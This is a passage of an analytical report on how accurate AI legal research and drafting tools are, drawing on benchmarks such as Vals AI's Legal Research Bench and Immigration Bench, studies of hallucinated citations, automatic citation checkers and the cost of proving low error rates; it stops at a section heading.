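Users can want very different things from the same product. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) describes how Vals AI and the funder NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models as a first point of contact for people with civil legal problems, such as those who cannot afford a lawyer. The published results cover 252 scenarios under the law of six US states. GPT-5 played the person seeking help, and the models could search the web and ask follow-up questions. An automated judge scored each conversation against rubrics written by experts.

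The models met 78 to 87 percent of the criteria for explaining legal concepts, but only 30 to 50 percent for identifying a specific local service, such as a legal-aid group or a court's self-help center. They often named a national directory instead, so the user would still have to work out which of the listed programs serves the area. The best of the 23 models, Qwen 3.8 Max, met 76.37 percent of the criteria overall, below the 80 percent that Vals AI had set for a dependable first contact.

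An organization's results would depend heavily on why people contact it. A model in the middle of both ranges would meet 82.5 percent of the criteria for explanations and 40 percent of those for referrals. Overall, it would meet about 78 percent if nine in ten criteria concerned explanations, and about 61 percent if half did.

Accuracy also varies between users within a single area of law. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026) has 262 expert-written questions on US immigration, asked from the viewpoint of seven kinds of user. The top model, Claude Fable 5.1, met 75.4 percent of the criteria, whereas it scored 88.5 percent on the short tasks that Guha and colleagues collected. For users with temporary protection from deportation, including those who came to the country as children, no model met more than 63.9 percent. Every model was better at explaining general rules than at applying them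 to the person asking.

Users also differ in how much they tell the software. One lawyer may ask whether a non-compete clause is enforceable, while another adds the state, the employee's job and the date of signing. A product that answers the first question without asking for these facts is guessing. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a test of whether models recognize such ambiguity, as well as how they reason. Scale AI, which evaluates AI models, and a Singapore government agency built the test with 1,860 scenarios under Singapore law. On Immigration Bench, however, models that asked more questions earned credit for gathering facts but gave no better legal guidance.

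### Which sources the product can reach

Customers who buy the same product often connect it to different sources. One may pay for a full case-law database and link its own document system, while another uses only web search. Access to sources can have a large effect on performance. The models that Drozdov and colleagues tested had an all-pass rate 22.5 points lower on average without their search and reading tools.

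Commercial legal tools can have gaps in their data. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* describes a test in which legal tools did worse than ChatGPT at surveying one statute across all 50 US states. Rayan Krishnan, the head of Vals AI, suggested that some tools might not cover every state or might have outdated data. A firm that practises in one well-covered state might never notice the gap.

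A connected source helps only if the model uses it properly. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, the search program placed the right provision among its first five results 93 percent of the time. In those cases, the citation was right only 77 percent of the time. Bad sources can also do harm. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) reports that models tend to rely on false information from an authoritative-looking source over their own correct knowledge. A firm that links a folder of superseded memos may therefore get worse answers on some questions than a firm that links nothing.

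### Changes in the law and in the model

A customer's error rate can change over time even if its software and files stay the same. On Immigration Bench, the models met 64.0 percent of the criteria on established law but only 7.3 percent of those on rules from 2025 and 2026. If recent rules account for 10 percent of the criteria in a firm's questions, the models would meet about 58 percent overall. If new policies raise that share to 40 percent, they would meet about 41 percent. Web search raised the average score by 10.4 points on employers' questions, but by no more than 6.0 points on questions from any other kind of user. Even with search, the best model met only 43.1 percent of the criteria on recent rules.

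Older changes in the law seem to cause less trouble for agents that can search. Drozdov and colleagues included 66 questions that depend on whether a rule is still good law, and the all-pass rate on these was 28.7 percent, close to the average for the whole test. The immigration changes probably caused more trouble because they were very recent. Vals AI also points out that the relevant information is scattered across agency memos, immigration courts and legal practice.

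Vendors also replace the model inside a product, which can improve results for some customers and worsen them for others. In the tests by Lincoln and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the same average F1 across the 26 items, 0.769. A vendor that switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.4 could truthfully report that overall quality had not changed. But F1 would rise from 0.727 to 0.929 for a customer that uses the product to find how long each contract runs, and fall from 0.895 to 0.475 for one that uses it to find payment deadlines.

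## Why the last errors are the hardest to remove

On the easier legal tests, where models get about nine in ten answers right, scores now rise by only two or three points a year. Four things could explain the slowdown. The remaining questions may be rare and difficult. The deciding fact may be missing from the documents. Experts may disagree about the right answer. And proving very high reliability may take so many test cases that nobody can tell whether a product has achieved it. Much of the evidence comes from Legal Research Bench, Vals AI's test of open research questions.

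### Legal Research Bench

Fifteen practising US attorneys, with an average of 15 years of experience, wrote and reviewed the test's 413 questions. They invented facts so that models could not answer from memory, and kept only questions whose answers were objective enough for attorneys to agree on.

In one of the five public questions, a Virginia haulage company chooses two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer. A finance company buys them and leases them to the haulier. The compressors fail, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the haulier stops paying rent. The haulier must keep paying, because under Virginia's commercial code a business that leases equipment in this way owes the rent once it has accepted the goods, even if they later break down. The question's rubric has 12 points.

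Each point has a weight of one, two or three, and at least one point with a weight of three covers the central legal conclusion. An answer must meet every point and also pass a source check. If any link is invalid or leads to something other than the cited authority, the whole answer fails.

Claude Opus 4.8 came first among the thirteen models that Drozdov and colleagues tested, with 85.4 percent of the weighted marks but an all-pass rate of 42.9 percent. GPT-5.5 followed with 83.4 and 40.0 percent, and the weakest model, GPT-5.4-mini, had 68.0 and 12.6 percent.

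The model often left out important points. In 29.5 percent of all answers, it missed at least one of the most heavily weighted points in the rubric. Many of the other failed answers lacked a statute or controlling case that the attorneys considered necessary. Another 4.3 percent of all answers met every point in the rubric but failed the source check.

On the trailer question, three models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight genuine authorities but missed one of the 12 points. Kimi K2.6 met all 12 but cited nothing. Grok 4.3 never searched the case-law database and earned 76 percent of the marks.

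Vals AI keeps a live leaderboard for the 208 questions it holds back as a test set. The table shows results by area of law from that leaderboard (Drozdov and colleagues) on 5 November 2026, when it covered 91 models. Some questions belong to more than one area.

| Area of law | Questions | Average all-pass rate | Best model's all-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 30 | 48.8% | 80.0% |
| Administrative and regulatory | 66 | 39.9% | 69.7% |
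| Civil litigation | 27 | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Business and commercial | 43 | 30.7% | 62.8% |
| Constitutional and civil rights | 38 | 29.0% | 55.3% |
| Criminal | 57 | 27.8% | 59.6% |
| Immigration | 11 | 26.3% | 54.5% |
| Family | 22 | 15.9% | 45.5% |

### Are the remaining questions rare and difficult?

Developers tend to fix the most common causes of error first, because each repair removes many errors. Suppose a product makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 answers. Ten common causes produce 50 errors each, and 250 rare causes produce two each. Repairing the ten common causes cuts the error rate from 10 to 5 percent. To halve it again, the developer has to repair 125 rare causes, which are hard to notice because each produces only two errors in 10,000 answers.

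On Legal Research Bench, different models tend to fail on the same questions, which suggests that the remaining questions are difficult and that the failures are not just random slips. Drozdov and colleagues found an intraclass correlation of 0.40 between the models' results on the same question. This measure is 0 when one model's result gives no information about another's, and 1 when all the models pass or fail together.

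A model has about a 56 percent chance of passing a question that another model has passed, and about a 16 percent chance if the other model failed it. These chances are *p* + *r*(1 − *p*) and *p*(1 − *r*), where *p* is the overall pass rate, 27.2 percent, and *r* is the correlation.

Still, the two models' failures only partly overlapped. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 52 questions that GPT-5.5 failed, and GPT-5.5 passed 39 that Claude Opus 4.8 failed. A lawyer with both models' answers would have had at least one fully correct answer to about 52 percent of the questions, compared with 43 percent from the better model alone, but would still have had to work out which answer was correct.

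The clearest sign of a hard question is that it requires reconciling legal authorities, such as comparing several states' rules or deciding which of two conflicting precedents applies. Every model did worse on the 116 questions of this kind, with an average all-pass rate of 20.4 percent, compared with 29.9 percent on the rest. Longer rubrics don't explain the gap, because the reconciliation questions had slightly fewer rubric points on average (9.0 compared with 9.5). Drozdov and colleagues found that the odds of passing were still about a third lower after adjusting for the number of points and sources.

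But these questions make up 28 percent of the test, so they are not rare, and they don't explain most of the failures. About 69 percent of failed answers were to questions that required no reconciliation. If models did as well on reconciliation questions as on the others, the all-pass rate would rise only from 27.2 to 29.9 percent. The number of required points had a larger effect. The all-pass rate was 41.8 percent for questions with six points or fewer and 15.2 percent for those with 13 or more, as one would expect when errors compound. Rarity probably matters more in contract review, where older models missed almost every instance of some unusual clauses.

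The models that worked longest on hard questions were often not the most accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 used the fewest turns of any model, 11.7 per question. Kimi K2.6 used nearly 100 turns and 112 tool calls, yet had an all-pass rate of 15.5 percent. GPT-5.5 cost $7.34 per question, about two and a half times as much as Claude Opus 4.8, and scored slightly lower. The newer models show the same pattern. On the November leaderboard, Muse Spark 1.3 Max and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 55.29 percent, but they cost $0.59 and $23.06 per question, respectively.

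These comparisons show that a buyer cannot judge an answer's reliability by how long the software worked on it. Extra time may still help any one model, because the comparisons are between different models. When Drozdov and colleagues looked at individual runs, they found that the stronger agents spent more of their effort reading and verifying authorities and less on repeated searches.

### When the deciding fact is missing

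Some questions cannot be answered correctly from the material provided. Sehwag gives the example of someone caught speeding on a Singapore expressway who asks what the penalty will be. The answer depends on the type of vehicle, the speed and how many demerit points the driver already has. Similarly, software that reviews a supply contract cannot report the liability cap if the cap is in a schedule that nobody uploaded.

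When a fact is missing, a model should ask for it or explain what the answer depends on. *LexPilot* (2026), which tests how well models advise laypeople on Chinese civil cases, instructs them to do this. If the facts are sufficient, the model is told to predict whether the court will support each claim fully, partly or not at all. If a legally required fact is missing, it is told to name the fact, explain why it matters to the court's decision and ask one question about it.

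Models often answer questions that leave out necessary facts instead of asking for those facts. The Singapore test that Sehwag describes contains 760 such questions. Without web search, the models asked no clarifying question in about 39 percent of these cases, and on average they asked about only 39 percent of the facts that the experts had identified as relevant. Telling a model to ask more questions might not help much, because the models also asked unnecessary questions in about 28 percent of the cases where they already had enough information.

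*Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) reports a similar problem in eligibility decisions. When the researchers withheld information about one requirement, standard models still issued a decision. Giving a model the legal standard did not ensure that it would notice when it lacked the facts to apply it. The researchers' system, SPEC, identified the missing information and reported that the case was inconclusive, so better design can prevent at least some of these errors.

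The right level of caution is hard to set because legal reasoning always relies on some unstated assumptions. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a legal conclusion followed from a text. The models' most common error was to say that a conclusion followed when the text left the matter open. Formal logic programs tended to make the opposite error, often treating a conclusion as open because the text did not state some condition explicitly. Human annotators disagreed mostly about whether a text gave a conclusion enough support, especially when the sentences were long and complex.

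Missing facts limit how many questions a product can answer, but they don't force it to give wrong answers. If 5 percent of a customer's questions depend on documents missing from the file, an ideal product would answer the other 95 percent and flag the rest. A better model can't raise that 95 percent, but the customer can by supplying the documents.

Missing facts also seem to explain only part of the errors in current tests. In the Singapore test, when models with web search asked about every missing fact, they still reached the right conclusion only 55.6 percent of the time. They reached a wrong one 32.1 percent of the time and no conclusion 12.3 percent of the time. Models with web search were particularly weak in their knowledge of the law, meeting only 56.5 percent of the criteria for recalling the correct rules.

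### When experts disagree

Measuring an error rate requires a standard for the right answer, and lawyers do not always agree on one. The three attorneys who checked the judge for Drozdov and colleagues had an agreement rate of only 83.4 percent. The paper's table describes this figure as agreement between pairs of attorneys, which would mean that the three split two to one on about a quarter of the points, but its text describes it as agreement with the majority, which would mean that they split on about half.

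The attorneys applied a detailed rubric to questions chosen for their objective answers, so they would probably disagree more about ordinary legal advice. If two experts agree on 83.4 percent of points, a product that copied one expert's judgments exactly would score 83.4 percent against the other's. A higher score may only mean that the product has learned one expert's preferences.

Graders of law exams can disagree widely about the same answer. *BenGER*, a benchmark for German law (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), describes an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders scored 15 beginners' exams on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42 percent of grades were within one point of the answer's mean. The gap between the highest and lowest of 23 grades is larger than the usual disagreement between two graders.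 If the grades roughly follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen graders would typically differ by about two points, which is still a lot on a scale where 4 is a pass.

Some disagreement comes from vague grading instructions. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) found that legal experts' agreement on the correctness of the same outputs improved by 11 percent when they judged each piece of information separately instead of scoring the whole answer out of five. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) found excellent agreement between two lawyers who graded issue by issue. But that test used real court judgments as its standard, so a court had already settled the questions lawyers might have disagreed on.

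Better instructions cannot remove a disagreement about the law itself. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three Thai bar examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 exam answers. The graders agreed closely where the rules prescribed how to grade. Where the rules did not cover a question of interpretation, the examiners split between two coherent readings, and the models overwhelmingly adopted the majority's reading.

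A developer who chooses a model judge for its agreement with a panel of experts will therefore tend to get one that favours the majority reading. A product trained on that judge's scores could learn to present a contested point as settled. The product's measured accuracy would rise, but a client with a good argument for the minority reading would get worse advice.

Disagreement limits what a single score can show, but a product can still give good advice. Where courts disagree, a good memo describes the disagreement and explains which view is more likely to prevail. Lawyers can write a rubric for such a memo, and 27 questions in Legal Research Bench are about agreement or disagreement among courts. The models averaged an all-pass rate of 17.9 percent on these questions, so they could improve a lot even where experts agree that the law is unsettled.

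### What it costs to prove a low error rate

Suppose a product's true error rate is *e* and a tester checks *n* randomly chosen cases. The chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below *e*, the tester must find no errors in enough cases to bring this chance down to 5 percent. For small error rates, that takes about 3/*e* cases.

The numbers of cases in the table are approximate. The cost column is based on four attorney-hours per case, the time each question in Legal Research Bench took to build. The last column shows how many cases the tester needs if one error turns up.

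| Error rate to show the product is below | Cases needed, with no errors | Attorney-hours | Cases needed, with one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 120 | 50 |
| 1% | 300 | 1,200 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 12,000 | 4,700 |

Twelve thousand hours is about a year's work for six lawyers. A product that answered all 413 questions in Legal Research Bench correctly could still have an error rate of up to about 0.7 percent on such questions.

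A product can also meet the standard and still fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.5 percent, it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 300 cases without an error. With a true rate of 0.1 percent, ten times better than the test is meant to show, the chance is 74 percent.

The same problem makes small improvements hard to detect. Suppose a developer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting that a new version makes a fifth fewer errors, using the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance and separate samples for the two versions. Detecting a drop in the error rate from 10 to 8 percent takes about 3,200 cases per version, while detecting a drop from 1 to 0.8 percent takes about 35,000. Running both versions on the same cases can reduce these numbers, but a developer whose error rate is already low will still often be unable to tell whether a fix worked.

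All these calculations assume perfect grading. A grader who wrongly fails 1 percent of correct answers would report about 30 errors in 3,000 cases for a product that made none. AI models used as graders can be much less accurate. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge and human raters both graded GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. They agreed 88.3 percent of the time, and when they disagreed, the judge was usually too strict. It passed 62.1 percent of the answers, while the raters passed 72.0 percent.

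In Legal Research Bench, the judge wrongly failed about one in ten points that most of the attorneys passed, and wrongly passed about one in six that most of them failed. To prove an error rate below 1 percent, a tester would need lawyers to check the points the judge failed and at least a sample of those it passed.

Testers can often spend less than four hours per case, though. Much of that time goes into writing a question and its gold answer, which testers can reuse for many products. Simpler tasks also take much less time to check. If a lawyer can confirm in five minutes whether a contract contains a certain clause, 3,000 cases take 250 hours. Litigation teams already rely on similar sampling when they review large collections of documents.

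Old test results become less useful when the law changes, the vendor replaces the model or a developer trains on the test questions. An agent can also give different answers when asked the same question again. Drozdov and colleagues ran each question only once per model, so their results don't show how often this happens. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined the consistency, robustness, predictability and safety of 15 models on two general benchmarks. It found that recent gains in capability had produced only small improvements in reliability.

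### Evidence that the gap is closing

Models have kept improving at legal research despite these obstacles. On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard of Drozdov and colleagues with an all-pass rate of 55.77 percent, and three other models scored 55.29 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the original study, scored 43.75 percent on the same 208 questions. All the models in that study came out between February and June 2026, so the best score rose by 12 percentage points within months.

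Models have also improved in family law, the hardest area. The best of the original thirteen models answered six of the test set's 22 family law questions fully correctly, and Gemini 4 Carbon answered ten. These numbers are small, but nothing in them suggests that progress has been confined to the easy questions.

Better access to sources can remove some errors. Astra for Law adds a legal search index and instructions to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tested it on 200 questions from Legal Research Bench, and Riley reports that it got 54 percent fully correct, compared with 38.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra with only web search, both at their highest reasoning effort. The index and instructions therefore removed about a quarter of the failures without any change to the model. Astra for Law also found 24 percent more of the reference cases on case law questions. On a separate set of questions, it retrieved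 up to 54 percent more of the target passages from the correct opinions.

Access to court decisions may not be the main reason for the gain. In Vals AI's own test, GPT-6 Astra could search CourtListener, which also supplies Astra for Law's cases, but scored only 39.42 percent. This suggests that most of the gain came from finding the right passages and from the instructions, although the questions differed, and the effort settings may have too. OpenAI also used questions that Vals AI licenses to outside companies, who could tune their products to them. Even taken at face value, 54 percent is about what the best general models now score without OpenAI's index.

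A new model can improve much more on one kind of work than it does on average. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a trial in which Legora used the model to check draft accounts against 41 documents. The model found all four errors Legora had planted, including a £500,000 gap in the revenue note. Legora measured an improvement of nearly 40 percent over the previous model on this workflow, but only about 3 percent on average across its benchmark of legal tasks. Checking that figures match is exhausting for people, but it has a definite right answer, so it largely avoids the problems of missing facts and expert disagreement.

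The apparent slowdown near 90 percent is also partly arithmetic, because removing the same share of errors adds fewer points when fewer errors remain. On the LegalBench tasks of Guha and colleagues, a gain of 2.5 points since GPT-5 removed 18 percent of the errors, while a 12-point gain on Legal Research Bench removed 21 percent of the failures. If each new generation of models removed a fifth of the remaining errors, LegalBench's error rate would take 11 generations to fall from 11.4 percent to below 1 percent, even with no mistakes in the answer key.

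## Errors a reader can see and errors a reader cannot

Lawyers correct the mistakes they notice, so two products with the same error rate can leave very different numbers of mistakes in the work that reaches a client or a court. Williams therefore separates how often an error occurs, which is all an accuracy figure measures, from how much harm it does and from how likely someone is to catch it in time.

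The expected harm from one kind of error is *f*(1 − *c*)*h*, where *f* is the number of errors, *c* is the catch rate (the share that a check finds before anyone uses the work) and *h* is the average harm from an uncaught error. Suppose a product writes 1,000 memos that contain 20 invented cases, and five of the memos miss a controlling authority, a decision the court must follow. If checking catches 95 percent of the invented cases and 20 percent of the missing authorities, one invented case and four missing authorities remain. Halving the number of invented cases would cut the product's total errors from 25 to 15, but the number left after checking would fall only from 5 to 4.5.

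Legal work can contain errors of commission, such as an invented case, or errors of omission, such as leaving out an authority it should include. Errors of commission, which are present in the text, are generally easier to find, though some are much easier to find than others.

### From invented cases to missing ones

An invented case is the easiest error to find, because a database search usually exposes it in seconds. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a litigant without a lawyer who cited a nonexistent case, "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", to a federal court in Nevada. Such errors still reach courts when nobody checks. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that had recorded 2,203 court cases with hallucinated material, 1,264 of them from 2026.

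A wrong page reference takes a little longer to find. US lawyers usually cite the exact page that supports their point, so the reader has to open that page to check it. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gives the example of a brief that cites page 112 of a decision, which covers remedies, instead of page 105, which covers the right to notice. The harm is often small, because the case does support the claim.

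The reader may have to study the whole opinion to find out that a real case does not support the claim at all. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found in *Hallucination-Free?* that a Westlaw tool had stated the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*. This kind of error also reaches courts. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a lawyer filed a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. The authorities it cited were real, but the appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments.

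Overruled cases are even harder to spot, because an old opinion contains no sign that a later court rejected it. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a service that lists how later decisions have treated a case, but the check can fail if they look up only the cited case. In one example from Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI stated the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes *Casey*. A lawyer who looked up *Reynolds* would have found that no court had overturned it and that it seemed to confirm the answer.

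When an answer omits an authority, the reader has nothing to look up. Williams cites a New York judge who said that AI-generated filings that ignore controlling decisions of the state's Appellate Division are a major problem. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls invented cases the simplest failure. It argues that testers should check each important claim against both the authority the answer cited and the authority it omitted, taking account of the date and jurisdiction.

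### Does finding an omission mean redoing the work?

Williams argues that a lawyer can find an omission only by redoing the work the tool was meant to do, so reviewing the output cannot be enough, even in principle. A lawyer who doesn't already know the controlling case can learn that the memo lacks it only by searching for it. If the lawyer finds nothing new, the search has still taken the time the tool was supposed to save.

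This is a good argument about open-ended research but too strong as a general rule, because sometimes a list of what the work should cover already exists. In the Crestview assignment, a lawyer with an index of the data room could check within minutes whether the memo mentions every contract, though the index would not show whether it covers every important clause. Checklists can also help the software itself, and they were part of the Parthenon kit that Geng and Liu used to reduce Claude Sonnet 4.6's misses.

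A summary of a single document is easier to check for gaps, because everything that belongs in it is in the source. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats hallucinations in summaries of sworn testimony as inevitable and focuses on showing human checkers the omissions and unsupported claims.

In open-ended research, a second search by an AI tool can sometimes find omissions with much less labor than a search by a person. Teams of attorneys at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling a survey of state unemployment insurance laws. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested a research tool called STARA on 1,647 yes-or-no questions from this survey. STARA found five states with self-employment assistance laws or equivalent programs that the attorneys had left out.

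Afane and colleagues found that about three quarters of STARA's apparent false alarms were real provisions that the attorneys had missed. Counting these as correct raised its precision from 76 to 94 percent. Some of the researchers had helped build STARA, but they confirmed these provisions by checking the statutes.

But the second search has to be good. On the same questions, Lexis+ AI had a recall of 29 percent, so its failure to find a law was weak evidence that no such law existed. Westlaw AI had a recall of 91 percent but a precision of only 50 percent, little better than answering "yes" to every question. The precision measured for both tools may be too low, because the researchers corrected the attorneys' omissions only when they rescored STARA. Westlaw also limited questions to 300 characters, which forced the researchers to cut much of the context.

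A second search also helps less if it tends to miss the same things as the first. If each of two searches misses 10 percent of the relevant authorities and their misses are independent, both will miss 1 percent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.40, which is the correlation for whole answers on Legal Research Bench, both will miss 4.6 percent. A lawyer is therefore more likely to catch omissions by searching in a different way, such as starting from the statute and looking for cases that cite it, than by putting the same question to a similar product.

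### The Stanford study of Lexis and Westlaw

Between March and May 2024, Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, ran the first systematic test of commercial legal research tools that use retrieval. They registered their 202 questions with an outside body beforehand, so they could not later select the ones that made the tools fail. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, such as questions on which courts disagree. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

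Legal experts then judged whether each answer was correct and whether its sources supported it. Suppose a user asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The answer "yes" is correct, and *Obergefell v. Hodges* supports it. If the answer cites *Miranda v. Arizona* instead, it is still correct, but the source is irrelevant. Magesh and colleagues counted that kind of answer as hallucinated, along with any answer that contained a false statement. They counted "yes" without a citation as incomplete, because it makes no false claim about a source.

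By this definition, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on just over one in six questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so on a third. Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately. Ask Practical Law AI did so for only about 19 percent, because 62 percent of its answers were incomplete, so a product can keep its hallucination rate down by saying little. Length probably contributed to the Westlaw tool's higher rate, since a longer answer contains more statements that could be false. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

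The study counted few omissions as errors. Graders labelled an answer correct if what it said was right, even if it did not fully address the question. The range of 17 to 33 percent therefore mainly reflects errors in what the answers said, and the share of answers with something wrong or missing must have been higher.

These rates are out of date because, as LLRX points out, the tested products predate Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. Both vendors disputed the findings, and Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had shown a lower error rate. The questions were also deliberately difficult, so the rates probably overstated the errors in everyday use even in 2024.

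### What newer tests show

Later research has not directly updated the earlier results for the leading products. Vals AI tested three legal research tools and ChatGPT on 200 questions in October 2025, but Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* reported that the market leaders were absent. The results did show that accuracy still doesn't guarantee good sourcing. ChatGPT scored 74 percent, close to the best legal tool's 78 percent, but *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* quotes the project's leader as saying that ChatGPT was weak at finding and citing authoritative sources.

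In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems they had built from two search programs and four language models. The questions concerned the EU's data protection regulation and a civil code in French. One system using GPT-5 made at least one unsupported or false claim in 20.1 percent of its answers on data protection and 8.3 percent of those on the civil code, the lowest rates of the eight. Systems using the much smaller Llama 3 8B made such claims in up to 48.3 percent of answers.

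GPT-5's errors were spread thinly across its answers. On data protection, only about 1.5 percent of its claims were faulty, but each answer contained almost 18 claims on average. On the civil code, 11 of its 14 faulty answers contained just one bad claim. A reader who checks only a few claims in such an answer will usually miss the bad one.

Newer models do not always invent fewer cases. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations in the responses. The share of citations that did not exist or named the wrong case fell from around 25 percent with early models to 1.23 percent in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less famous decisions, which are harder to verify.

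### Automatic citation checkers

Software can do some of the verification. To test how well, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements, most of them wrong, that language models had made about what a case decided. The checkers were language-model agents that could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court decisions, and read the opinions they found.

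GPT-5 was the most sensitive checker, with a recall of 84.4 percent, but its precision was only 40.8 percent. For every 100 errors in the test, it found about 84 and raised about 120 false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, had a recall of 62.8 percent and a precision of 76.1 percent, so it found about 63 and raised about 20 false alarms.

The table shows the recall of three checkers for each kind of error.

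| Kind of error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Case name and citation do not match | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Quotation is not word for word | 95.2% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| Case does not support the claim | 83.2% | 60.3% | 48.9% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 18.9% | 50.9% |

A lawyer with a commercial database can easily catch a wrong page number in a citation, but these were the hardest errors for GPT-5 and Gemini to catch. One reason is that about a fifth of the opinions they retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which often exist only in Westlaw and Lexis. Gaps in CourtListener, a free database, also caused false alarms. Of the 132 correct citations in the test that could not be found there, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 percent as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25.0 percent.

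Better access would not solve the whole problem. Verma gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the claim. They caught 93 to 100 percent of citations to an unrelated case. When the citation gave the right case but the wrong page, they caught 37 to 61 percent of the errors in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent of those in briefs. The models tended to accept a page because it discussed the right topic. Some of these apparent misses may be correct answers, since a nearby page can also support the claim. Legal analysts who reviewed a sample agreed with the test's labels 84 to 88 percent of the time.

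A checker with many false alarms can still save work. Suppose a brief has 100 page references, five of them wrong. At the rates Verma measured on briefs, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort would flag about four of the wrong references and 14 of the correct ones. A lawyer who checked only the flagged references would open about 18 pages instead of 100 but miss one error. Claude Opus 4.6 would flag only about eight references and miss two of the five errors.

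Neither test covers the errors that are hardest to find. CourtListener does not record whether a case is still good law, so a checker that relies on it can easily approve an overruled decision. A program that checks the citations in a brief also would not normally look for a case that the brief never cites.

### Complete work and invented facts

A product can be very thorough and still make things up. Artificial Analysis measures both in its current version of Harvey's benchmark. Three model judges score each document against the rubric, and a separate check compares the document with the task's source files to find hallucinations. A hallucination is material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point, and minor if it is a real error but unlikely to affect the legal interpretation. A task with a material hallucination gets no credit.

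| Model | Criterion pass rate | Material hallucinations per task | All-pass rate after the hallucination check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| Grok 4.7 (Xhigh) | 92.8% | 0.74 | 9.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (High) | 92.5% | 0.03 | 13.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 90.6% | 0.03 | 8.6% |

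Muse Spark 1.3 got more points right than any other model in the top 15, but it came tenth because it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task. If these were spread randomly across tasks, only about 19 percent of its tasks would have none, compared with 97 percent for Astra for Law. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra at high effort had criterion pass rates within half a point of each other, but Grok produced about 25 times as many material hallucinations.

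OpenAI's models have by far the lowest hallucination rates in the table, and one of the three judges, GPT-6 Sol, is also from OpenAI. Artificial Analysis reports that its judges showed minimal preference for their own work, and it averages all three to limit any bias. The check is also limited to statements that conflict with the client's files or have no basis in them, so it might not catch a mistaken view of the law.

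The two leading products on these measures call for different kinds of review. A lawyer who checked every factual statement in a Muse Spark memo against the files would often find a serious error. The same check on an Astra for Law memo would usually find none, but the memo would still fail three or four points on a 60-point rubric, based on the product's criterion pass rate. Few of those failures can be invented facts, so most are probably omissions or errors of legal judgment. The lawyer would need a checklist, a second search or a good knowledge of the subject to find them.

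## How accurate is accurate enough

The usual argument that 90 percent accuracy falls short has five steps:

1. A product that is right nine times in ten still makes mistakes.
2. Some of those mistakes are expensive.
3. Users cannot tell which outputs contain the mistakes.
4. Users therefore have to check every output.
5. The checking takes up much of the time that the product saves.

Accuracy near 90 percent is too low for court filings and large deals, but it is enough for some cheaper work, where accepting a few mistakes costs less than looking for them.

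### Objections to the argument

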